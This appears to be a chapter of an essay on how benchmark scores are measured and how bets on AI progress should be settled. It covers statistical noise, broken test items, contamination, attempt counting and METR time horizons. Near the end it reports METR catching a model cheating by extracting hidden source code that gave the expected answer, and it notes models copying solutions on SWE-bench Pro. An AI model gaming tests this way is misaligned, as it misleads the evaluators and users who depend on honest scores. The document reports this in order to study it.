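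Averaging several runs works better. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. That variance is irrelevant to a bet on those exact questions, so the bettors can make the result as steady as they like by adding runs.

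### Related questions and close rankings

The basic formula also assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller calculated the standard error with and without an adjustment for such clusters, using results from Anthropic's models. The adjustment roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, DROP measured the models about as precisely as a ninth as many unrelated questions would have. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which consists of the same school maths questions in several languages. It rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, so the effect depends on how alike the questions in each cluster are. If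 Ana and Ben took all 20 leases from one landlord, who used the same template each time, they would have much less evidence than 20 unrelated leases would provide.

Two systems tested on the same questions will both tend to get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the differences question by question, which lets it detect smaller gaps between the systems. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if we treat their results as unrelated. With pairing, 8 points is enough, and if the tester also averages many runs, 2 to 4 points can be enough.

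Liu and colleagues applied a paired test to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood on 30 July 2026. Among the top thirty systems, they compared each with the one directly below it and found that luck could explain the difference in all 29 pairs. The top two had each solved 396 of the 500 problems. All of the top ten had solved the same 285 and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 problems distinguished them.

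Neighbouring systems typically differed by one problem in their totals, but there were about 61 problems that only one of the two solved, split roughly 31 to 30. The gap would have had to be about 16 problems, or roughly three percentage points of the total score, to make luck an implausible explanation. Even this understates the uncertainty, because the leaderboard has only one run of each entry.

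The test did separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on a larger version of SWE-bench, which has 2,294 problems, but the systems there also ranged much more widely in ability. Failing to separate two systems doesn't prove that they are equally good. In an example that assumes the models' answers don't vary between runs, Miller estimates that a set needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point difference.

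A bet on which company will be first on a leaderboard can therefore depend on a single problem, and a bet on this leaderboard would also have needed a rule for ties. Manifold's market on FrontierMath scores had a similar rule, which assigned a score exactly on the boundary between two ranges to the higher range.

### When a correct answer fails

The answers used to grade an evaluation set can be wrong, and the standard error does not account for this. In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given the code of a real program and a description of a fault, and has to fix it. The fix is accepted if it passes automated tests that the model does not see. The program's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so another fix may solve the problem and still fail.

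OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to address flaws in the original SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 original problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second audit, of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138.

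In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single fault in a program for finding mathematical roots, but its tests also checked the fixes for two other faults. Another 5.1% had other defects.

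Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, at least 82 of the 500 problems (about 16%) are flawed. If no system could pass these without having seen the original fixes or the tests, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. A higher score would then suggest that the system had seen some of them.

But a flawed test can still accept some correct solutions. A model might happen to choose the name `get_annotation`, or fix the two other faults while working on the first. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, although OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen some of the answers. Together, the top ten systems on the leaderboard solved 449 problems, or 90%. That leaves only 51 unsolved, so they must have solved at least 31 of the 82 flawed ones. A score above 84% is a good reason to check which flawed problems the system passed and how, but it doesn't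 prove that the system had seen the answers.

Flawed problems also affect scores below 84%. Two models that each solve 400 problems would both show 80% on the leaderboard. If 31 of the first model's successes are on flawed problems, it has solved 369 of the other 418, or 88%. If the second model solved no flawed problems, it has solved 400 of the 418, or 96%.

The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. Those were problems that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to have unfairly strict tests. The audit provides little evidence about the other 362 problems, and it was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because those turn up among the problems that models pass. OpenAI also sells models that compete on this benchmark, so outside evidence is useful. Liu and colleagues cite a separate, automated audit that found defects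 in more than a quarter of the tasks it examined, and removing them raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to developers but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, making the final decision, classed 200 as broken (27% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they classed 249 as broken (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public set is broken.

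This audit did find lenient tests that a partial fix could pass. The engineers named incomplete testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were not classed as broken, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some of these passes may be good fixes that got through a poor test, and others may be incomplete fixes or copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records.

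### When the test changes

Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath test and kept using it. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people were checking them. Version 2, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43, of which 12 had been corrected. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Comparisons between models therefore held up fairly well, but the outcome of a bet on a particular percentage could depend on which version was used.

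Epoch AI had made smaller changes before this. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because more and more of them were running out, and it reran only some recent models. In January 2026 it found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grading program, so Epoch AI regraded existing answers, and five model versions gained a point. The other was in the wording, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10%. Two versions of GPT-5.2 got both problems right. On a 48-problem test, two problems are worth about four percentage points, enough to move a score across a bet's threshold after the deadline had passed.

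Suppose Ana bet Ben in July 2025 that a model would score at least 80% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If each of those errors caused the right answer to be marked wrong, a model that made no mistakes would have scored only 62% on the original test, too low for Ana to win. Some of the errors may have been less serious, so the limit could be higher. Ana has a fair chance if the bet is settled on version 2, the corrected test.

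Ana can argue that she was betting on mathematics, not on mistakes in an answer key, and that Epoch AI may see little point in running new models on problems it knows to be wrong. Ben can reply that he bet on a particular test, partly because it was hard, whatever the cause, and that version 2 did not exist when they agreed the terms.

The person who would resolve an earlier version of Manifold's FrontierMath market had a plan in case the benchmark changed. They would ask Epoch AI for scores on the original problems and, if it couldn't provide them, make a best guess from public information. This plan favours the version the traders knew about, but the outcome could depend on an estimate of a score that nobody had measured. If Ana and Ben wrote only "FrontierMath Tier 4", they still have to decide which version counts.

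## Contamination: had the system seen the answers?

Contamination is a system's exposure to test questions or their answers, in training or during the test. It can make even a large, carefully corrected test misleading. Developers may not notice it, because they train models on so much text from the web.

Exposure doesn't always raise a score, because a model may retain nothing useful from a page it met once in training. The harm also depends on what the developer claimed. Suppose Ana and Ben test a system on 20 leases, and it translates all of them well:

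| What the system met | Example | Claim that fails | Claim that may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact item | The lease and its translation were in the training data | It can translate a lease it has not seen | It can reproduce this translation |
| A paraphrase | The same lease was there, with other names and rents | It can translate an unfamiliar lease | It can adapt a translation it has seen |
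| Items of the same kind | The developer tuned it on thousands of similar leases | It can translate contracts in general | It can translate leases like these |
| The answer, during the test | It found the translation with a web search | It can translate a lease that nobody has translated | It can find existing translations |

Tuning a system on items similar to those in the test is a borderline case, since the system never sees the test items themselves. A firm that only wants leases translated has no reason to object to a system tuned on leases. But such tuning can distort comparisons between models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found that newer models beat older ones trained with similar amounts of computing. When the researchers gave all the models the same extra training on the kind of task in the test, most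 of that lead disappeared.

### Dates and matching text

The quickest check is to compare the date the item first became public with the training cut-off, the date at which the developer says the training data ends. If the item came later, the model should not have seen it.

In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4, which had a cut-off of September 2021. They used easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved the ones from before 5 September 2021 and none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, without internet access. A run of harder problems might explain the sudden drop, but the link is hard to explain without memorisation.

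A model may have been trained on material from after its cut-off date. Developers keep adjusting a model after the main round of training, sometimes with newer material, and OpenAI said that GPT-4's data included a small amount from after its September 2021 cut-off. An exam held after the cut-off may also contain older questions, because examiners reuse them.

A developer can search the training data directly. A typical overlap search ignores punctuation and capitalization, splits each test item into short overlapping strings of words, and looks for those strings in the training text. OpenAI used 13-word strings for GPT-3. For GPT-4, it took three random 50-character pieces of each item and counted the item as contaminated if any piece matched. The developer can then remove the matching items from the test and see whether the score changes.

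Searching the training data for text that overlaps with the test finds copied questions but can miss reworded ones. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on the original questions, and the usual overlap search didn't detect the rewordings. The search can also raise false alarms, since an exam question that quotes a famous book will match the book even if the exam never leaked. Outsiders usually can't run the search because developers rarely release their training data.

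Some test authors add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to every file. Developers who want to keep the test out of their training data can delete any document that contains the code. Anyone can later ask a model to complete the code. If it can, its training data included a document containing the code, though that document may have been an article about the canary with no test items in it. A model's failure to complete the code is even weaker evidence that it never saw the test, because people who copy questions onto a forum usually leave out the code, and a model may have read the code without memorising it.

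### Testing the model's memory

Outsiders can also give a model part of a test item and see whether it can complete it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model completed none of the questions in a set published after its release. Mathematical skill isn't enough to predict a question's exact wording, so this is strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen the test.

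*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) applied a similar idea to the software faults in SWE-bench Verified. Models had to name the file that needed fixing from a description of the fault, without seeing the program. The best model named the right file 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for programs outside the benchmark. This is weaker evidence than the Qwen result, because the programs in SWE-bench are popular and a model could know how their files are organised without having seen those particular faults. But OpenAI's audit of the benchmark later found more direct signs that models had seen some of the fixes.

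A tester can check whether a system found answers during a test by reading its search log. Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* for AI search agents on three sets of difficult questions, including Humanity's Last Exam. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the score for a whole test would change by less than half a point. That could decide a close bet but would hardly affect anyone's view of what the agents can do. Blocking Hugging Face also doesn't stop agents from finding copies on other sites.

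### New questions

A tester who can't find out what a model has read can write new questions after the model is trained. GSM1k is an early example. It was modelled on GSM8k, a standard public test of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that critics suspected models were memorising. To build it, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write a little over 1,200 problems without help from AI, and matched them to the old ones on features such as the number of steps and how often humans solved them.

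A model that can do school arithmetic should score about as well on the new set as on GSM8k. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, according to the revised version of the study. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation, though the relationship was loose. The leading models of the day showed little or no gap. So GSM8k scores had overstated some models' ability, but the best models could do school arithmetic.

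The hard part of this method is matching the difficulty of the new problems to that of the old ones. If the new problems are slightly harder, a model that never saw the old ones will still score lower on the new set and look contaminated. Changing only the names and numbers in an old problem keeps the difficulty about the same, but a model that has memorised the steps can apply them to the new numbers. Publishing the new problems would also let later models train on them, so Zhang and colleagues kept most of GSM1k private.

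Contests regularly produce new questions. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects programming problems and their dates from contest sites, so a tester can test a model using only problems newer than its training data. One DeepSeek model did much worse on one site's problems published after about September 2023, close to when the model came out, so its scores on the older problems were probably too high.

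MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Balunović and colleagues (2025) used it to compare results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, and used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Most models did better on the 2024 questions than their 2025 results would predict, typically by 10 to 20 percentage points. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a 10-point gap for one model could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for gaps in the same direction across most of the models.

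Even a new competition can contain old problems. In February 2025 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist, searched the web for the new AIME questions and found near-copies of several of them on public question-and-answer sites, which a date check would have missed. The contest's writers had probably come up with the same ideas as other people.

### Caplan's midterms

A bet between Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, and Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, depends on a small private exam. Caplan himself raised the question of contamination. In January 2023, his *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* described giving ChatGPT the exam that his labour economics students had taken a few months earlier. He had predicted a C-, but ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D. He published the questions with his suggested answers and his reasons for each mark.

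Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon do much better. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, gives the terms:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It may take each exam only once.
- Caplan will grade the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of the six.
- The stake is $500. Barnett paid his in advance, and the terms say they already compensate him for expected inflation.
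- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist whom both accept. The judge can replace the exam with Caplan's next most recent one. If the judge excludes more than four exams, the bet is off.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A reader, Collin Gray, gave it the same exam, and Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73. An A started at 60, and only three students had scored higher. Caplan first thought that his January blog post, which contained all the answers, had got into the training data. Several friends who knew the field told him there was no new training data.

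The dates support his friends, because both the exam and the post came more than a year after GPT-4's main cut-off. They don't settle the matter, since its training data included a small amount of later material. GPT-4's mistakes are better evidence. Caplan's post gives "true" as the answer to two questions, one about whether licensing car mechanics will raise their wages and one about credit markets and education. GPT-4 answered "false" to both, and got 3 and 4 points out of 10. A model that had memorised the post should have got at least the true-or-false part right.

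Barnett ran and graded the exam separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and gave GPT-4 a 66 after one attempt with no hints. GPT-4 got the credit question right and the licensing question wrong again. The wording of its answers also differed throughout between the two runs, which would be odd if it had been reciting an answer key.

But GPT-4 may have known the books that the exam was about. Two of the questions asked what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued in print, and Caplan gave it full marks on both. If it had scored only its average for the other true-or-false questions on those two, its total would have been 63.5, still narrowly an A. Students were supposed to have read the same authors, so this knowledge is a fair way to earn marks, but marks earned this way are weaker evidence that GPT-4 can reason about economics.

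### What the second exam ruled out

Caplan then tested GPT-4 on the first exam he had set for a new course on public policy. On 3 April, Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class.

The printed grading scale mistakenly sets an A at 50 to 120 points, though the six questions, worth 15 points each, add up to only 90. The heading also dates the exam to autumn 2023, which was still months away, so Caplan may have adapted it from another document. The scale's mistake doesn't affect the grade, because GPT-4 got 82% of the available marks, well above the 60% needed for an A on the first exam.

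This result rules out the explanation that had worried Caplan, because his January post contained none of these questions and there were no earlier exams from the course to memorise. GPT-4 might still have read texts relevant to two of the questions. One asked for the argument of an essay that Caplan had already published, and the other asked how he explains liberal Californians moving to Texas. Without those two questions, GPT-4 would have scored 49 out of 60, which is still 82%.

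The first question is the most informative because it gives numbers and requires a calculation. A policy saves 800,000 years of life but lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year, and the student has to find the population above which the policy does more harm than good. The answer is 80 million, and GPT-4 got full marks.

A reader saw contamination happen while testing this question on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. In one mode, Bing Chat found Caplan's post, which contained the answer, but did its own calculation and got it wrong. The reader then changed the question to a 10% loss of quality and 732 years of life saved, which made the answer 7,320. Bing Chat replied that it did not have enough information. Gray gave the new version to GPT-4, which solved it using the same steps as before. So GPT-4 had not simply memorised "80 million", though we can't tell from one problem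 with new numbers whether it had learned the method from many similar ones.

Whether contamination matters depends on the claim. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam (2023)* warns that ChatGPT's exam result does not show any understanding of computer science, because of what may have been in its training data. The same caution applies to Caplan's exams. But the bet is about grades, and a student's A counts even if they practised on old questions.

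Two exams are also weak evidence of how reliably GPT-4 would get an A from other economists. The day after Caplan's post, *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) reported the opposite result on a different exam. Several readers asked whether the author had used GPT-4 or the weaker free version. Without knowing that, nobody could tell whether the two results conflicted.

### Has Caplan conceded?

After the first A, Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me". He had expected a C that year and perhaps a B in three years. He still refused to concede, because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Those odds imply a high opinion of the AI, since a system with a 90% chance of an A on each of the six exams would get at least five As about 89% of the time if the exams are independent. Barnett said he was not yet sure that current AI could win.

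The bet was still open a year later. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions that opened in March 2024, says Caplan had yet to lose a public bet. In February 2025, a list of related markets on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put his chance of winning this one at 7%. He does not have to pay before the deadline.

Contamination could become a bigger problem by then, because the terms don't mention training data. Using the most recent exams helps, since nobody had written them when the two men made the bet. But Caplan has put exams and answers on his blog before, and a model released in late 2028 could have been trained on any he posts before then. Barnett could also choose a model tuned on Caplan's lectures, or one that searches the web during the exam. Only Barnett can appeal, so Caplan has no way to exclude an exam because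 it leaked. Each successful appeal also brings in an older exam, which has had more time to leak.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer may also have the test because it paid for it. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished problems, which should have made contamination unlikely. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for the best earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

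Critics objected that readers had taken FrontierMath to be independent, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership with OpenAI until around the time o3 launched. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and said it had verbally agreed not to train on them.

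Epoch AI then added that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI was still finishing that set in January 2025, so nobody could have used it to check the December score.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a developer that keeps a promise not to train on a test can still benefit from having it. The developer can use the scores to choose between versions of a model, to improve the harness, or to decide what kinds of mathematics to train the model on. These uses can raise the score more than they raise the model's ability in mathematics, even though they don't put any answers into the training data.

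If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the 50 whose solutions were held out, and the two groups are equally hard, access to the solutions probably helped. But 50 problems are enough to detect only a large effect. For a model that scores around 25%, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be luck. Holding out the solutions also protects the test less than holding out the problems would, because someone with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them.

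If Ana and Ben bet on whether OpenAI's next model will beat Google's on FrontierMath, they could remove OpenAI's advantage by counting only problems that neither company has seen. With fewer problems, though, luck would affect the result more.

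## How many attempts are allowed and how they are counted

Suppose a system translates the same lease ten times and gets it right three times. Someone could cite any of the three good drafts to show that it can translate leases, but a law firm that plans to use its translations without checking them would be more concerned with the seven bad ones. A score or a bet therefore needs a rule for how many attempts the system gets and whether it must succeed once, usually or every time.

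### At least once, or every time

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

A tester estimates them by running the system n times on a task, where n is at least k, and counting the successes, c. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, then:

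pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose three of ten runs produce good translations. There are 120 ways to choose three runs from the ten. All three runs fail in 35 of these combinations, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. All three succeed in only one combination, so pass^3 is 1/120, or less than 1%.

The pass@k formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex. According to the paper, putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives answers that are too low on average. If a system succeeds half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. When a tester runs it twice, the simpler method gives 0% if both runs fail, 75% if one succeeds and 100% if both do. Over many such tests, these results average 62.5%. The Codex formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

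The number of runs can also differ between models in the same study. *PythonSaga* (2024) describes a comparison that used 200 runs per problem for open models and 20 for commercial ones. The formula keeps such scores comparable, though those based on 20 runs are noisier.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an AI agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, to test agents that deal with customers. This measure suits customer service because a shop can't process a refund eight times and keep the best result. The retail part of the test has 115 tasks, such as cancellations, returns and changes of address, according to *CAST* (2026). GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

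An ordinary success rate may not show how consistent a system is. Suppose two systems each succeed in half of their runs. One always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 50%. The other has an even chance on every task, so its pass@8 is over 99% and its pass^8 is 0.4%. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the ordinary success rate, which would give the first system a score of 1 and the second 0.25.

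Most real systems are somewhere in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved four of them twice. Its success rate per run was 13%, its pass@2 was 17% and its pass^2 was 8%. If all the problems had been equally hard, the second run should have added about five new solutions, but it added only two. The comparison isn't perfect because one run used the ordinary web app and the other used Epoch AI's harness.

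### Who picks the successful attempt

pass@k counts a success even if the system has no idea which of its attempts was right. Suppose a model answers a maths question ten times. It gives the correct answer three times, the same wrong answer five times and other wrong answers twice. A person with the answer key will find the correct one. A majority vote will choose the wrong one. If the model has to pick its own best answer, the result depends on whether it can recognise a good argument.

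A developer could describe any of these as "ten attempts". But when the model votes or chooses for itself, it submits one answer without help, using about ten times as much computation. When a person chooses after seeing the results, they have done part of the task.

The difference is easy to calculate for a true-or-false question with three independent attempts:

| Chance of being right on each attempt | Majority vote is right | At least one attempt is right |
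|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 60% | 65% | 94% |

Voting raises the score of a model that is usually right and lowers the score of one that is usually wrong. Counting the best attempt raises both, and a model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would score about 88% with three attempts. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it doesn't suit a task like translating a lease, where ten attempts will probably all differ.

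pass@k is a fair measure of usefulness when checking is cheap and reliable. A programmer with good automated tests can generate ten fixes and keep one that passes. With leases, a bilingual lawyer might have to read all ten drafts, which could take longer than translating the lease. With pictures, most people can look at ten and pick one in under a minute.

### Ten images for each prompt

Alexander's bet on image generation allowed that kind of choice, since one good image in ten was enough for a prompt and three of the five prompts were enough to win. We can calculate how demanding this was if we assume that the images are independent and equally likely to be right.

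If each image has a 10% chance of being correct, all ten images for a prompt fail with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35, so the prompt succeeds with probability 0.65. The chance of succeeding on exactly three of the five prompts is 0.34, on exactly four 0.31, and on all five 0.12. Alexander therefore has a 77% chance of winning with a model that gets nine out of ten images wrong.

| Chance per image | At least one of ten images is right | Win with ten images per prompt | Win with one image per prompt |
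|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |

To give Alexander an even chance of winning, the model would need a 50% success rate with one image per prompt, but only 6.7% with ten. Two people could therefore agree that a model draws these scenes correctly one time in ten and still disagree about whether it "can" draw them. That rate is good enough for someone who wants a single picture for a blog, but not for a publisher that wants to print thousands of pictures without looking at them.

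Assuming that every prompt has the same chance of success can greatly overstate the odds of winning. Surge AI's raters accepted 11 of DALL-E 3's 50 images, or 22%. If that rate had applied to every prompt, the model would have met the bet's terms more than 99% of the time. But it got only two prompts right, because nine of the 11 accepted images were of the cat. The images for a prompt may also not be independent. If a model draws "a bell on its tail" incorrectly in one image, it may make the same mistake in all ten.

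A limit on attempts also has to cover unpublished ones. Someone who dislikes the first ten images and generates ten more has had twenty attempts, and a developer that privately tests many versions of a model and reports the best has also had extra attempts. Caplan's bet with Barnett avoids some of this problem by letting the AI take each exam only once.

### What ten runs can show

Testers often run expensive tests only a few times, which leaves the success rate very uncertain. If a system fails all n independent runs, its true success rate is probably below 3/n. This is because a system with a success rate of p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Ten failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to nearly 30%, and 100 failures with a rate of up to about 3%. GPT-5 failed 100 more times on each of ten FrontierMath problems,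 which is fairly convincing evidence against a 10% chance per try on any of them but does not rule out a 1% chance.

A few successes also leave a wide range of plausible success rates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten.

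The 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten attempts and 31% to 83% for six in ten. The intervals overlap a lot. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would split those successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time.

Other results suggest that the newer version was better. It completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that simulation before. Testers can learn more from each run by counting steps, because a count of complete attacks treats a run that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 2. In its first ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

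The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, but AISI reported three of ten in a later post and did not explain the change. The difference hardly affects an estimate of what GPT-5.5 can do, but it would decide a bet on whether the model succeeds in at least 30% of attempts.

Even a single success matters for security, because an attacker may be able to keep trying. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, defenders might shut the attacker out after a failed attempt.

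### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon combines reliability with difficulty. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and METR also calculates it for 80%. Length means how long the task takes a human, not how long the model works. METR points out that a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

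METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cyber-security, and fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. We can write it as:

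chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR finds the 80% horizon from the point on the same curve where the chance is 80%.

Horizons at the two levels can differ widely. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as two hours and 17 minutes at 50%, and 25 minutes at 80%. On the same original set of tasks, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months later, were four hours and 49 minutes at 50%, and 27 minutes at 80%. A bet that the horizon would double within those months would have won at the 50% level and lost badly at 80%.

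Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon further. Extending GPT-5's curve to 98% gives a horizon of about one minute. That is only an extrapolation, and METR does not report horizons at such high levels, partly because a few broken tasks could distort them.

The estimates have also become less certain as models have improved. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find where its success drops off, and the best models now fail few of its tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

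The result can also depend on how testers count cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
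| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model succeeds honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 4/10 if cheating counts as failure, 4/7 if the cheating runs are left out, and 7/10 if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure suits a claim about what the model does when someone gives it the task. It may underestimate what the model could do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Leaving the cheating runs out avoids that problem, but when METR did this, it lost all the data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider its results from any of the three methods a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks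 and the long-term trend that the model it tested was not far ahead of its rivals.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is third-hand, so anyone betting on it would need METR's own number, with its success rate and interval.

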